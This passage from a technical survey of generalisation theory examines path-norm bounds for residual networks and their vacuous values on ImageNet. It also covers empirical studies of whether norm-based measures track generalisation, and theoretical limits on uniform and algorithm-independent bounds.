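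Loss augmentation lets the bound use the largest activation on the training data instead, even though new images might produce larger ones. It replaces the loss with one that takes its maximum value whenever an activation exceeds a chosen limit. The new loss is never smaller than the original, so a bound on its expected value also bounds the expected error. If the limit is the largest activation on the training data, the two losses agree on every training example, so the training error does not change. For hidden layers, the new loss has to rise gradually near the limit, because approximating the weights also shifts the activations slightly.

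For convolutional networks, it is enough to measure single patches. In Nong and Ledent's version, the term for layer ℓ becomes

S_ℓ = (largest length of a patch entering layer ℓ) · W_ℓ · ‖A_ℓ‖_p · (product of the *later* layers' spectral norms)

Ledent and colleagues' low-rank bound changes in the same way, and their 2019 bound already used measured patches. In Nong and Ledent's experiments, the best values of p rose after this change, which means the norm-based part of the bound had become more competitive with parameter counting.

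Suppose a network has ten layers with spectral norm 2, and every image or patch entering a layer has norm at most 1. In the original bound, the term for each layer contains the product of the other nine norms, 2⁹ = 512. With measured activations, the product is still 512 for the first layer, but it falls to 32 for the fifth and 1 for the last. The exponential dependence on depth remains for early layers, although with p = 0.5 the bound raises the product to the power 0.2, which reduces 512 to about 3.5.

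Removing the remaining product requires measuring how sensitive the output is to changes in each hidden layer. Ledent and colleagues noted in 2019 that Wei and Ma had done this for smooth activations, which do not include the ReLU. Nagarajan and Kolter's alternative contains a factor that becomes large when the input to any unit is close to zero, where a ReLU switches on or off.

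## Residual networks: a bound that can be computed, and its value on ImageNet

In a residual network, or ResNet, a skip connection carries a block's input past its layers and adds it to their output, so the layers only have to compute a correction to the input. The bounds of Golowich and colleagues and of Barron and Klusowski do not cover such networks, because both assume that each layer feeds only the next one. Corollary 7 of Neyshabur and colleagues allows any network without loops, but it has the factor 2^(L−1) and does not cover pooling. Nobody could therefore properly test the path-norm bounds on a standard image classifier until a 2024 theorem removed these limitations.

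### Networks as graphs

Gonon and colleagues describe a network as a directed graph without loops. Each node is a unit, and each arrow from one unit to another has a weight. The depth L is the length of the longest path. A unit can apply a ReLU, pass on the sum of its inputs unchanged (an identity unit), or output the k-th largest of its inputs, which for k = 1 is max-pooling.

This is enough to build a ResNet. A skip connection is an extra arrow with weight 1. A unit that averages K inputs is an identity unit with K weights of 1/K, and a convolution is the large, mostly zero matrix from the previous section. After training, batch normalisation becomes an identity unit with one weight and a bias, and its scale counts in the path norm like any other weight. The framework excludes attention layers and activations that are not positively homogeneous, such as SiLU.

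A small residual network with one input shows what changes:

h₀ = 2x

h₁ = h₀ + 0.5 · σ(3h₀)

f(x) = 4h₁

It has two paths of different lengths. The product of the weights is 2 · 1 · 4 = 8 along the skip connection and 2 · 3 · 0.5 · 4 = 12 through the correction, so their sum is V = 20. In a chain of eight such blocks, a path can take the skip connection or the correction at each block, which gives 256 paths. Only one passes through all eight corrections, while 70 pass through exactly four.

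For a block with many units, h + Uσ(Wh), the all-ones pass multiplies the vector of values by I + |U||W|, where I is the identity matrix. *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks* (E, Ma and Wang, 2019) writes the path norm of a whole ResNet as a product of such matrices. If s is the largest row sum of |U||W|, the correction adds at most s times the largest value entering the block, so each block multiplies the largest value by at most 1 + s. In the example, s = 0.5 · 3 = 1.5, so 1 + s = 2.5 and the product is again 2 · 2.5 · 4 = 20.

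With s = 0.1, fifty blocks multiply V by at most 117, but with s = 1 the limit is about 10¹⁵. Since 1 + s is at most e^s, V grows by at most the exponential of the sum of the corrections' norms. If the norms add up to 5, that factor is at most 148, however many blocks there are. So a skip connection keeps the path norm small only if the corrections are small. Two randomly initialised layers with row sums of 77, as in the previous section, give s ≈ 5,900, so the 1 from the skip connection is negligible.

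### Rescaling across a skip connection

Under neuron-wise rescaling, the weight from u to v is multiplied by c_v/c_u. If a skip weight has to stay at 1, the units at its two ends must therefore share a factor. In a chain of blocks, each coordinate of h then has a single factor from the first block to the last, while the units inside the corrections keep their own factors. With eight blocks, 64 coordinates in h and 64 units in each correction, that leaves 64 + 512 = 576 free factors. If the skip weights could change, there would be 1,088 free factors.

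The restriction would matter to someone who wants to rescale a ResNet and go on training it. It doesn't matter for the bound, whose proof can use any weights on the same graph that give the same function. To normalise the example, we go through the units from the input to the output, as before:

| Unit | Sum of incoming weights | Incoming weights afterwards | Effect on outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
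| h₀ | 2 | 1 | skip weight 1 → 2, correction weight 3 → 6 |
| ReLU unit | 6 | 1 | 0.5 → 3 |
| h₁ | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 4 → 20 |

The result is

f(x) = 20 · (0.4x + 0.6σ(x))

At x = 1 both versions output 20, and at x = −1 both output −8. The path norm is still 20 and now multiplies the whole network, but the skip weight has changed from 1 to 0.4. The weights into max-pooling units, which are normally 1, change in the same way.

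### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 of the path-norm toolkit, which Gonon and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, covers every network of this kind. Suppose that V is the largest path norm in the class, adding up the paths to all outputs, and that no input coordinate exceeds B in absolute value, with B at least 1. Let G be the largest factor by which the loss can change relative to the length of a change in the output vector. Then the generalisation gap, averaged over random training sets, is at most

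4 · G · B · C · V/√n

with

C = √(L · log((3 + 2P)K) + log(d · o · (3 + 2P)/(1 + P)))

Here o is the number of outputs, K is the largest number of inputs to a pooling unit, and P is the number of different pooling types, counting each k once. Without pooling, P = 0 and K = 1. Biases change d to d + 1, as before, but pooling units may not have biases. For a layered network with one output, the formula reduces to Barron and Klusowski's bound, up to constants.

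The proof begins, like Barron and Klusowski's, by normalising the weights as in the example, so that the weights into every unit are bounded at each peeling step.

A general graph has no layers to peel, so the proof instead sorts the units by their number of steps to the output and peels them in rounds. Skip connections can put the same unit one step from the output by one route and three steps by another, and such a unit takes part in several rounds. When a round reaches an input, nothing is left to peel there, so the proof sets that part aside and continues with the other units. After at most L rounds, only inputs remain.

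The units also differ in type, and contraction removes only one type of activation at a time, but the unit that best matches the random signs could be of any type. The proof therefore groups the units by type before each step and bounds the largest exponential over all units by the sum of the largest in each group. Identity units add 1 to the resulting factor because they have no activation to remove. ReLUs add 2, because of the absolute value, and so does each type of pooling. With P types of pooling, the factor is 3 + 2P, which is 5 for a ResNet, compared with 2 for Golowich and colleagues.

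Pooling needed a new contraction inequality, because a pooling unit takes several inputs. Let t and s be the lists of inputs that give the best results when the random sign is +1 and −1, and let w be the position of the largest entry in t. Then t_w = max t and −s_w ≥ −max s, so replacing the maximum with the single input at w doesn't lower the result for either sign. The proof then adds the other inputs with their own random signs. These terms average to zero, so by Jensen's inequality they cannot lower the average of the exponentials. Each input now has separate signs, which multiplies the number of exponentials by up to K in every round.

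For a ResNet with 3 by 3 pooling, each layer thus contributes a factor of 5 · 9 = 45 instead of 2. As in the original argument, these factors enter only through their logarithm, and log 45 is 3.8, compared with 0.7 for log 2. Gonon and colleagues add, without writing out the proof, that one need not count K in every layer if the pooling units form their own layers and no skip connection passes over them. For ResNet-152, the 152-layer version, this reduces the square root of the depth term from 24 to 13.

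Gonon and colleagues' later work on path products gives another way to derive a generalisation bound, by covering the possible lists of products with a grid. They say the bounds that follow directly from this method are looser than the one in Theorem 3.1.

### The value on ImageNet

The theorem's bound can be computed for a real network because computing V takes a single forward pass. Gonon and colleagues computed it for ResNets on ImageNet, with n = 1,268,355 images, which is 99% of the training set. Each image has d = 150,528 input numbers and belongs to one of 1,000 categories. After the usual normalisation, no input number exceeds B = 2.64. For ResNet-18, these values give C = 9.4 and a factor 4BC/√n of 0.088.

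With the cross-entropy loss, for which G is √2, the bound on the gap is about 0.12 · V. The training loss of these networks is typically between 1 and 2, so a useful bound must be of order 1, which limits V to about 10. If all 18 weight layers increase the values in the all-ones pass by the same factor, each can increase them by at most about 14%.

The measured value for PyTorch's pretrained ResNet-18 is 1.3 · 10³⁰, an average factor of about 47 per weight layer. Part of that factor comes from adding up the paths to 1,000 outputs. The bound on the gap is then about 10²⁹. If V stayed the same, bringing the bound down to 1 would require about 10⁵⁸ times as many images.

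| Network | 4BC/√n | With the sharper C | L1 path norm V | L2 path norm | L4 path norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.088 | 0.060 | 1.3 · 10³⁰ | 250 | 7.2 · 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-34 | 0.11 | 0.072 | overflow | 110 | 4.9 · 10⁻⁶ |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.082 | overflow | 2.0 · 10⁸ | 6.7 · 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-101 | 0.19 | 0.11 | overflow | 2.9 · 10⁹ | 3.0 · 10⁻⁴ |
| ResNet-152 | 0.23 | 0.13 | overflow | 8.9 · 10¹⁰ | 1.5 · 10⁻⁴ |

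For the four deeper networks, the calculation overflowed the 32-bit format, whose largest number is about 3.4 · 10³⁸. The theorem does not strictly apply to any of these networks, because they were trained on randomly cropped images and the calculation uses statistics from uncropped ones, but this mismatch cannot account for 29 orders of magnitude.

No choice of the margin threshold γ gives a meaningful bound for classification accuracy. A larger γ reduces the bound through G, which is 2/γ, but more training images then count as errors. At γ = 5, more than two thirds of them already do for ResNet-18. The largest margin on any training image is only about 30, so above that value every training image counts as an error, which alone makes the bound exceed 1.

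### Why the smaller norms don't help

The L2 path norm of ResNet-18 is only 250, and the L4 path norm, the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the path products, is below 0.00001. Replacing V with the L4 norm would make the inequality false, because the formula would then put the gap below one millionth, far less than the gap such networks really have.

The copying argument described earlier shows that any guarantee based on the L2 norm must also depend on the width. The bound based on V gives such a guarantee, because V is at most the L2 norm times the square root of the number of paths, but that square root is astronomically large. In ResNet-18, V is 5 · 10²⁷ times the L2 norm. Gonon and colleagues consider bounds based on these norms worth looking for and leave the question open.

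### Pruning, depth and more data

Setting a weight to zero removes every path through it, so sparse networks should have much smaller path norms. To test this, Gonon and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), then removed the smallest 20% of the weights in each convolutional layer and the smallest 10% in the last layer. They reset the remaining weights to their values after epoch 5, trained for 85 more epochs and repeated the procedure.

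After 19 rounds of pruning, about 1.4% of the convolutional weights were left. V had fallen from about 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁷, and the average factor per layer from 47 to 9. Test accuracy was higher than the unpruned network's for the first 11 rounds. By the last round it had dropped, but was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. These figures come from a single run.

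A network can classify ImageNet well with a path norm many orders of magnitude below the usual one, so standard training produces a far larger V than the task requires. But 10¹⁷ is still 16 orders of magnitude too large, and after 19 rounds the reduction had already lowered accuracy. Nobody has shown whether a different training method, such as a penalty on V itself, could reduce V the rest of the way without ruining the classifier.

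The path norms of the pretrained networks roughly increase with depth, although deeper ResNets usually classify better. The trend is clear only for the L2 norm, and even there ResNet-34 has a lower value than ResNet-18. The L4 norm falls from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152. Depth is also not the only difference between the networks, because from ResNet-50 on, the blocks have three convolutions instead of two and the researchers used a second version of the PyTorch weights.

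They also trained ResNet-18 on a half, a quarter and so on down to 1/32 of the images (about 40,000), with three random seeds for each size. V showed no clear trend with the size of the training set and seemed to depend more on the number of training epochs.

### Where the thirty orders of magnitude come from

Gonon and colleagues suggest several reasons why the bound is so large. It allows for an input that activates every path at once, whereas a real image switches off many units. It also sums the absolute values of the path products, although the network's slope on a given image is a signed sum in which many of them cancel. They would prefer a bound that depends on the average slope over the data. The theorem also does not account for weight sharing, and it counts all nine inputs to a max-pooling unit even though only one passes through.

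Of these reasons, pooling explains at most a factor of nine, or one order of magnitude, because ResNet-18 has a single pooling layer. The longest paths run through 17 ReLUs. If each ReLU were active for half of the images, independently of the others, such a path would be active for one image in 131,072, which would account for about five more orders of magnitude. This leaves cancellation to explain most of the excess. The L2 norm supports this, since it is roughly the size the sum would have if the signs of the path products were random.

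Weight sharing could in principle shrink the class, but V is the same whether or not the weights are shared. A refinement that kept V would have to reduce the factor in front of it from 0.088 to about 10⁻³⁰, and sharing alone seems unlikely to do that. A bound that uses sharing well would probably need a different norm.

A better constant might not make the bound useful. Like any uniform bound, it is uninformative for a class that can fit random labels, and Gonon and colleagues note that we don't yet know whether networks with a limited path norm can still do this in practice.

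### A norm that charges for each ReLU

E, Ma and Wang had dealt with residual networks in 2019 by changing the norm. Their weighted path norm multiplies the absolute product of each path by 3 for every ReLU on it. In the small example, the skip path still counts 8 but the other path counts 3 · 12 = 36, for a total of 44. The Rademacher complexity of all residual networks with a weighted path norm of at most Q, for inputs between 0 and 1, is then at most

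3Q · √(2 log(2d)/n)

with no factor for depth or width.

The 3 in the norm is chosen to cancel the largest factor that each step of peeling can introduce. The input to a ReLU in a later block is a weighted sum of earlier ReLU outputs and of the original inputs. Removing the absolute value around the signed sum doubles the contribution of the earlier ReLUs but leaves that of the inputs unchanged, because a class of linear functions contains the negative of each of its members. In the worst case, the total is 2 + 1 = 3 times the complexity of linear predictors. E and colleagues point out that the older path-norm bound, by contrast, includes a factor of two for every block, even on paths that skip it.

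The dependence on depth is therefore now in the norm, and its size depends on the corrections. A block now contributes up to 1 + 3s instead of 1 + s. For fifty blocks, this raises the largest possible norm by a factor of 2.7 when s = 0.01, from 1.6 to 4.4, and by a factor of about 4,200 when s = 0.1. A network of this depth has 102 weight layers, so a factor of √L is about 10. The weighted norm is therefore better for very small corrections, and the 2024 theorem is better for larger ones. Neither helps with ResNet-18 as trained, because the weighted norm can never be smaller than V.

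E and colleagues also bound the expected error itself, for networks trained with a penalty on the weighted norm. They assume that the target has norm F in the Barron space, which contains the functions that depth-2 networks of any width can approximate with weights of limited size. One can divide the hidden units of a depth-2 network among the residual blocks. The skip connections carry the input unchanged and add up the blocks' outputs, so every path passes through at most one ReLU and the weighted norm stays below 12F at any depth. With m units in each of N blocks, the approximation error is at most 16F²/(N · m), and the remaining error is of order F/√n, up to a factor of √log d.

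They calculate that the second term would grow like 2^N with the older path-norm bound and like (N · m)^(3/2) with the bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. However, the constants are large. For F = 1 and 784 inputs, the second term does not fall to 1, the largest possible value of their loss, until there are about 1.6 million examples. The result also assumes a single output, a squared loss with outputs cut off at 0 and 1, and no ReLU after the addition. They acknowledge that the result does not explain why residual networks generalise without the penalty.

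### Residual bounds from 2026

Another way to keep the corrections small is to build the limit into the network. Huang, Sun and Wu (2026), in *On Compatible Generalization Bounds of Deep Residual Networks*, multiply every correction by T/L, where L, here only, is the number of blocks and T is a constant. As the number of blocks grows, each one changes its input less, and the network approaches a differential equation that runs for a time T. Their theorem covers both the network and this limit. It requires bounded data and a limit A on the norms of all the weight matrices and biases. For ReLUs, its main term is proportional to

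(B · √(2 log(2d)) + 1 + T(1 + 2A)) · e^(2TA²)/√n

where B limits the size of the data.

The number of blocks, L, does not appear in the formula. The exponential can be understood as a product over the blocks. Each block's correction has norm at most TA²/L, which is doubled to account for the absolute value, so each block contributes a factor of at most 1 + 2TA²/L. The product of these L factors is at most e^(2TA²). For T = 1, this is about 7.4 at A = 1, 2,981 at A = 2 and 66 million at A = 3. The formula omits a factor for the number of outputs and other factors that depend on T and A.

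Compared with earlier results that covered both the network and its limit, Huang and colleagues improve the rate to 1/√n and need weaker assumptions about how the weights vary from block to block. One term in their theorem lowers the bound for some activations but is zero for the ReLU. Standard ResNets have no factor of T/L in front of their corrections. One could absorb this factor into the weights, but A would then have to grow with the depth, and the exponential would grow with A.

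*A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) instead keeps norms and depth inside a logarithm. Its parameter-counting bound scales as the square root of the ratio of the class's dimension to the number of examples, times the square root of that logarithm. ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so for the ImageNet training set the square root of weights over examples is about 3, before constants and logarithms. This is vacuous, but about 28 orders of magnitude below the path-norm bound for the same network.

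## Do norm-based measures follow the generalisation of trained networks?

Theorists often defend a vacuous bound by arguing that its constants are loose but its form is right. If so, the norm in the bound should at least be larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap, even when the bound is too large to guarantee anything, as with the value of 10²⁹ for ResNet-18. Testing this weaker claim requires many trained networks and a way to compare their ranking by norm with their ranking by generalisation gap.

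### Ranking two thousand networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, carried out the first large study of this kind. They varied seven settings: batch size, learning rate, depth, width, optimiser, weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training. Each setting had three values, and they trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. They stopped training when the training loss reached 0.01, because otherwise this loss alone could have predicted which networks generalised better. Before computing any norm, they merged batch normalisation into the preceding convolution. Repeated runs and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total to more than 10,000 networks.

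The study uses Kendall's τ to compare the ranking of networks by norm with their ranking by generalisation gap. Each pair of networks scores +1 if the network with the larger norm also has the larger gap, and −1 if it has the smaller gap, and τ is the average score over all pairs. Suppose three networks have norms of 1, 2 and 3 and gaps of 10%, 14% and 12%. Two pairs agree and one disagrees, so τ = (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

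A high τ over all pairs can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that reflected depth perfectly, and was otherwise random, would reach 0.36. For each of the seven settings, they therefore also compute τ within groups of three networks that differ only in that setting, and average it over the groups. Ψ is the mean of these seven averages. The depth-only measure would have a Ψ of 0.11.

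| Measure | Depth | Dropout | Learning rate | Weight decay | τ, all pairs | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.91 | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.14 | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.73 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| Sum of squared weights | 0.33 | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| The same sum after balancing the layers | 0.91 | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
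| L2 path norm | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| True gap plus random noise | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The noise in the last row has a standard deviation of two percentage points, so the row shows how well a slightly inaccurate measurement of the gap itself would do.

Deeper networks generalised better in this collection but had larger products of norms, so both products rank networks of different depths in almost exactly the wrong order. On depth, they do no better than counting weights. The spectral product also ranks networks wrongly, on average, for each of the other six settings. Many norms fail on dropout, because more dropout reduced the generalisation gap but increased the norms.

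The fifth row shows the effect of rescaling. As described earlier, layer-wise rescaling can reduce the sum of squared weights to L · P^(2/L), where P is the product of the Frobenius norms. Jiang and colleagues include this quantity under another name. It ranks networks of equal depth in the same order as P, so the two rows differ only on depth, where the correlation is −0.91 for P and 0.91 for the rescaled sum. Rescaling raises Ψ from 0.05, the value for the sum of squares of the weights as trained, to 0.38.

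The path norm does best on depth. Its average over the other six settings is 0.21, so it orders about 60% of those pairs correctly, and its τ over all pairs is barely above that of the depth-only measure. (For dropout, the paper's appendix has −0.19 instead of 0.27, so that entry is uncertain.) The pattern is similar on SVHN, with 0.99 for depth and a Ψ of 0.29. The study computes the L2 version of the path norm, which uses squared weights, so these correlations are not direct evidence about V, the norm in the theorems.

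A form of sharpness measured by perturbing each weight in proportion to its size had the highest Ψ of all the measures, 0.52. Jiang and colleagues warn that their networks were small and that even a carefully controlled correlation is only a small step towards showing a cause.

### Averages and worst cases

An average can hide a setting in which a measure always fails, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues looked at the worst case instead in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They trained similar networks with every combination of five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Ten runs of each of the 1,000 combinations gave 10,000 networks, 300 of which failed to fit their training data.

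Each comparison takes two combinations that differ in one setting, for example depth 2 and depth 3, and pairs every run of one with every run of the other. The sign-error is the share of these 100 pairs that the measure puts in the wrong order, so random guessing gives 0.5. Pairs whose gaps differ by no more than test-set noise don't count. Width hardly affected the gap, so this rule left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons of widths.

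Each of the 24 measures got every pair wrong in at least one comparison. Judging a measure by its worst comparison is a severe standard, and some measures did well in most comparisons. But when only depth varied on CIFAR-10, no measure, including the path norm, did much better than a coin flip on average. On SVHN, the path norm ordered the networks correctly in every comparison of depths. The 0.93 that Jiang and colleagues found for depth on CIFAR-10 therefore depends on which networks one trains. Most of their networks used dropout, for example, while Dziugaite and colleagues used none. The L2 path norm also mostly failed on depth for the ResNets in the previous section.

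Most measures correctly fell as the training set grew, but this is an easy test because they all divide by √n. Even so, the product of Frobenius norms sometimes grew fast enough to outweigh the division, mostly in shallow, narrow networks.

### Changing the optimiser

More recent measurements cast doubt on the path norm even for a fixed architecture and dataset. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on training sets of 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and changed only the optimiser or its learning rate.

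| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | starts near 10⁵ and falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | near 0.1, with no consistent direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | starts between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

The test error was nearly the same in all three cases. A norm that differs by a factor of a million between equally good networks cannot be measuring what makes them generalise. Dividing the norm by the margin did not help. With 10,000 images, a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate even reversed the direction in which the path norm moved as the share of wrong labels grew.

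The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted its training data. With Adam at 0.01, training accuracy reached 100% at about epoch 114, but the norm, which had started near 0.01, kept rising to about 1. Under SGD it slowly fell from about 500. Zhang and Louis suggest that scaling up the network's outputs can still reduce the cross-entropy loss at that stage, and that Adam amplifies this drift.

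There is a parallel in linear regression, where many weight vectors fit the data exactly and training selects one of them. If training selects the solution with the smallest Lp norm, for p between 1 and 2, its Lr norm keeps changing with n when r is below 2(p − 1) and levels off when r is above it. For example, the L1 norm keeps changing when p = 2, where the threshold is 2, but levels off when p = 1.25, where the threshold is 0.5. The same norm can therefore depend on n in different ways, depending on which solution training selects. This may also explain the ResNet-50 results, but that is a conjecture.

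Part of the problem may be avoidable. Zhang and Louis prove that, in networks whose function does not depend on the scale of some weights, as with batch normalisation, two training schedules can produce the same predictor at every step while the weights grow enormously under one of them. Merging batch normalisation into the weights, as Jiang and colleagues did, would remove this ambiguity but not the effect of larger outputs. Comparisons between networks trained by the same recipe may also be more reliable than comparisons across optimisers, for which Jiang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15.

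### Norms that grow with the training set

A useful bound should fall as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested whether norm-based bounds do this on MNIST, using fully connected networks with five layers and 1,024 units per hidden layer. They trained each network using SGD with a batch size of 1 until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data were comparable.

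As the number n of training images increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), while the distance of the weights from their initial values grew at least like n^0.4 and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to n. The bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and a related PAC-Bayes bound contain both of these quantities, and these bounds grew at least like n^0.68 despite their factor of 1/√n. With 16 times as many images, the error is about 3.3 times smaller, but the bounds are at least 6.6 times larger.

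Raising the margin threshold did not change this, but larger batches improved the bounds' behaviour, which may be partly why Dziugaite and colleagues saw the problem only in a few networks. V does not necessarily grow in the same way. In the ResNet-18 experiments of the previous section, V showed no clear trend with n, so a bound proportional to V/√n would still fall as n grows, though from a useless starting value.

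### A classifier that no uniform bound can explain

Nagarajan and Kolter argue that the problem lies in uniform bounds themselves, not just in the choice of norm. Removing functions that training never finds can tighten a uniform bound. They take this to its limit by keeping only the functions that training produces from typical datasets, and construct an example in which the bound is still useless.

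Each input has two parts, x = (x₁, x₂). The first part carries the label y = ±1 through x₁ = 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second part is pure noise with D coordinates, where D is much larger than n. Each coordinate is normally distributed with variance 32/D, so x₂ has a length of about √32. The classifier is linear and starts with all weights at zero. A gradient step of size 1 on each training example gives

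w₁ = 2nu and w₂ = y₁x₂⁽¹⁾ + … + yₙx₂⁽ⁿ⁾

where x₂⁽ⁱ⁾ is the noise in example i. The classifier has learned the signal in w₁ and memorised the noise in w₂.

On a new input, the signal contributes w₁ · x₁ = 4y. The noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 32√(n/D), which is about 1 for n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The signal is then four times the typical noise, so the classifier gets about one new input in 25,000 wrong. On a training example, w₂ also contains a copy of x₂, which adds about 32y to the output. The output is then about 36y, so the training error is zero.

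Suppose we replace the noise x₂ with −x₂ in every training example and leave the signal and the label unchanged. The output becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier misclassifies all of these examples. But the noise is symmetric, so the new dataset is exactly as likely as the original.

A uniform bound may ignore a set of datasets with total probability δ, here at most 1/4. It must hold for every pairing of a remaining dataset with a classifier learned from any remaining dataset. For a random dataset, the chance that the ignored set contains either it or its reversed version is at most 2δ, and so at most 1/2. Both versions therefore remain for some datasets, and for nearly all of these the classifier has an expected error close to 0 and an error of 1 on the reversed dataset. The bound must be at least as large as the difference between these errors, so it is close to 1.

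The familiar linear bound fails in the same way. The weight vector has length 6√n, so MB/√n is about 34 for every n. Dividing by the training margin of 36 gives 0.94 however much data is used, before including the factor of two from symmetrisation.

A similar effect appears in a real ReLU network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radii 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n points, with n between 4,096 and 65,536. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again gives a dataset as likely as the original. The network misclassified every point in the new dataset. The decision boundary bends around each training point, but these bends take up so little space that new points almost never fall into them.

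### How far the argument reaches

The argument rules out two-sided bounds, which limit the difference between training and expected error in both directions. It does not rule out a bound that only limits how far the expected error can exceed the training error, because on the reversed dataset the training error is the higher of the two. But existing techniques prove two-sided bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, although usually stated in one direction, also become nearly vacuous in their examples. They leave open whether uniform bounds can work for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

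Another reply is to bound a simpler classifier. Setting w₂ to zero removes the memorised noise, keeps the test error small and leaves so few weights that even a parameter-counting bound works. This bound explains why the simplified classifier generalises, but it cannot give a uniform bound on the original. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks also combine a simple rule with memorised fluctuations, and that bounds for compressed or randomised networks succeed because compression and randomisation suppress the fluctuations.

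The example is also artificial. The signal strength and the number of noise coordinates both depend on n, so each training set size has its own distribution. The theorem shows that a uniform bound can fail completely where learning succeeds, and the sphere experiment makes this plausible for ReLU networks, but neither shows that it happens on photographs.

### Bounds that ignore the learning algorithm

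Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved a more general limit that doesn't depend on uniform bounds. It applies to any formula that estimates the expected error from the training set and the learned function, without using information about which algorithm produced the function. If the training set has at most half as many examples as the VC dimension of the class, every such formula is off by about 1/8 or more for at least 49% of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

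A simple case suggests where the 1/8 comes from. Suppose a class can label 2n equally likely points in every possible way, and the training set contains n of them. A learned function that fits these n points may also be right on all the others, if the algorithm favours the true labelling. With a different true labelling, the same function may be wrong on half of the others, giving an error of 1/4. The training set and the function are the same in both cases, so the formula gives the same number, which must differ from at least one of the two errors, 0 and 1/4, by at least 1/8.

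Ordinary image classifiers meet the condition, because their VC dimension is far larger than their training sets. Gastpar and colleagues argue that the result applies to bounds based on the path norm, the Frobenius norm and the spectral norm, but they acknowledge that others disagree about which bounds it covers. The result also counts every combination of algorithm and distribution, including ones that nobody would meet in practice, so a norm-based bound could still be tight for SGD on natural images. The theorem implies that proving this would require an assumption about the algorithm or the data, which most published bounds lack.

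Knowing the algorithm is not always enough to estimate its error accurately. A parity function indicates whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd. Suppose an algorithm learns some parities from too few examples to distinguish them from all the others. When the data come from one of the others, it may return the same function. Any two parities disagree on half of all inputs, so the error is 0 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, and a single estimate must be off by at least 1/4 in one of them. In a similar problem with 11 labels, two functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, and this minimum rises to about 0.45. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend bounds for specific combinations of algorithm and distribution. Held-out data would give a good estimate of the error in any of these cases, but would not explain it.

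### Measured activations and Jacobians

Some newer bounds use more information about the trained network. The 2019 bounds of Wei and Ma and of Nagarajan and Kolter use measured activations and replace the remaining product of spectral norms with Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives that measure how strongly a later layer responds to small changes in an earlier one.

Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the next multiplies them by 1 and 10. Each layer has a spectral norm of 10, so the product of their norms is 100, but together the layers multiply both coordinates by 10. The spectral norm of their Jacobian is therefore 10. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian also excludes every unit that is off for the given image.

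These measurements describe the training images, so the proof has to show that new images behave similarly. ReLUs make this difficult because the Jacobian jumps when the input to a unit crosses zero. Wei and Ma therefore exclude ReLUs. Nagarajan and Kolter's bound becomes large because some unit inputs in a large network are always very close to zero. They count it among the bounds that are too large for realistic training sets, and they do not expect it to scale much better with n because it also contains the distance from initialisation.

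### A bound below 1 for two-layer networks

For networks with one hidden layer, measuring the path norm from the initial weights leads to a much smaller bound. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (April 2026) bounds the generalisation gap for inputs of length 1 by two terms, up to constants and logarithms. One is κ/√n, where κ is this path norm, and the other depends on the outputs of the hidden units at their initial weights.

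The change in a ReLU's output is not always proportional to the distance its weights have moved from their initial values, so the proof cannot use positive homogeneity in the usual way. For example, with an initial weight of 1 and an input of 1, moving the weight to 0 changes the output by −1, and so does moving it twice as far, to −1. The proof instead divides each unit's change in output by the distance its weights have moved, and sorts these distances into ranges that double in size. Each combination of unit and range gives a small class of functions. Covering all of these classes together adds only the square root of the logarithm of their number, so the width enters the bound only through a logarithm.

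The experiments used two tasks with two classes each:

| | MNIST, 1 or 7 | CIFAR-10, aeroplane or car |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Inputs | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Hidden units | 64 to 262,144 | 64 to 131,072 |
| Longest training | 20 epochs | 50 epochs |

With all constants included, the bound stayed below 1 at every width on both tasks, and none of the earlier bounds in the comparison did. The widest network has about 268 million weights, or 20,000 per training image.

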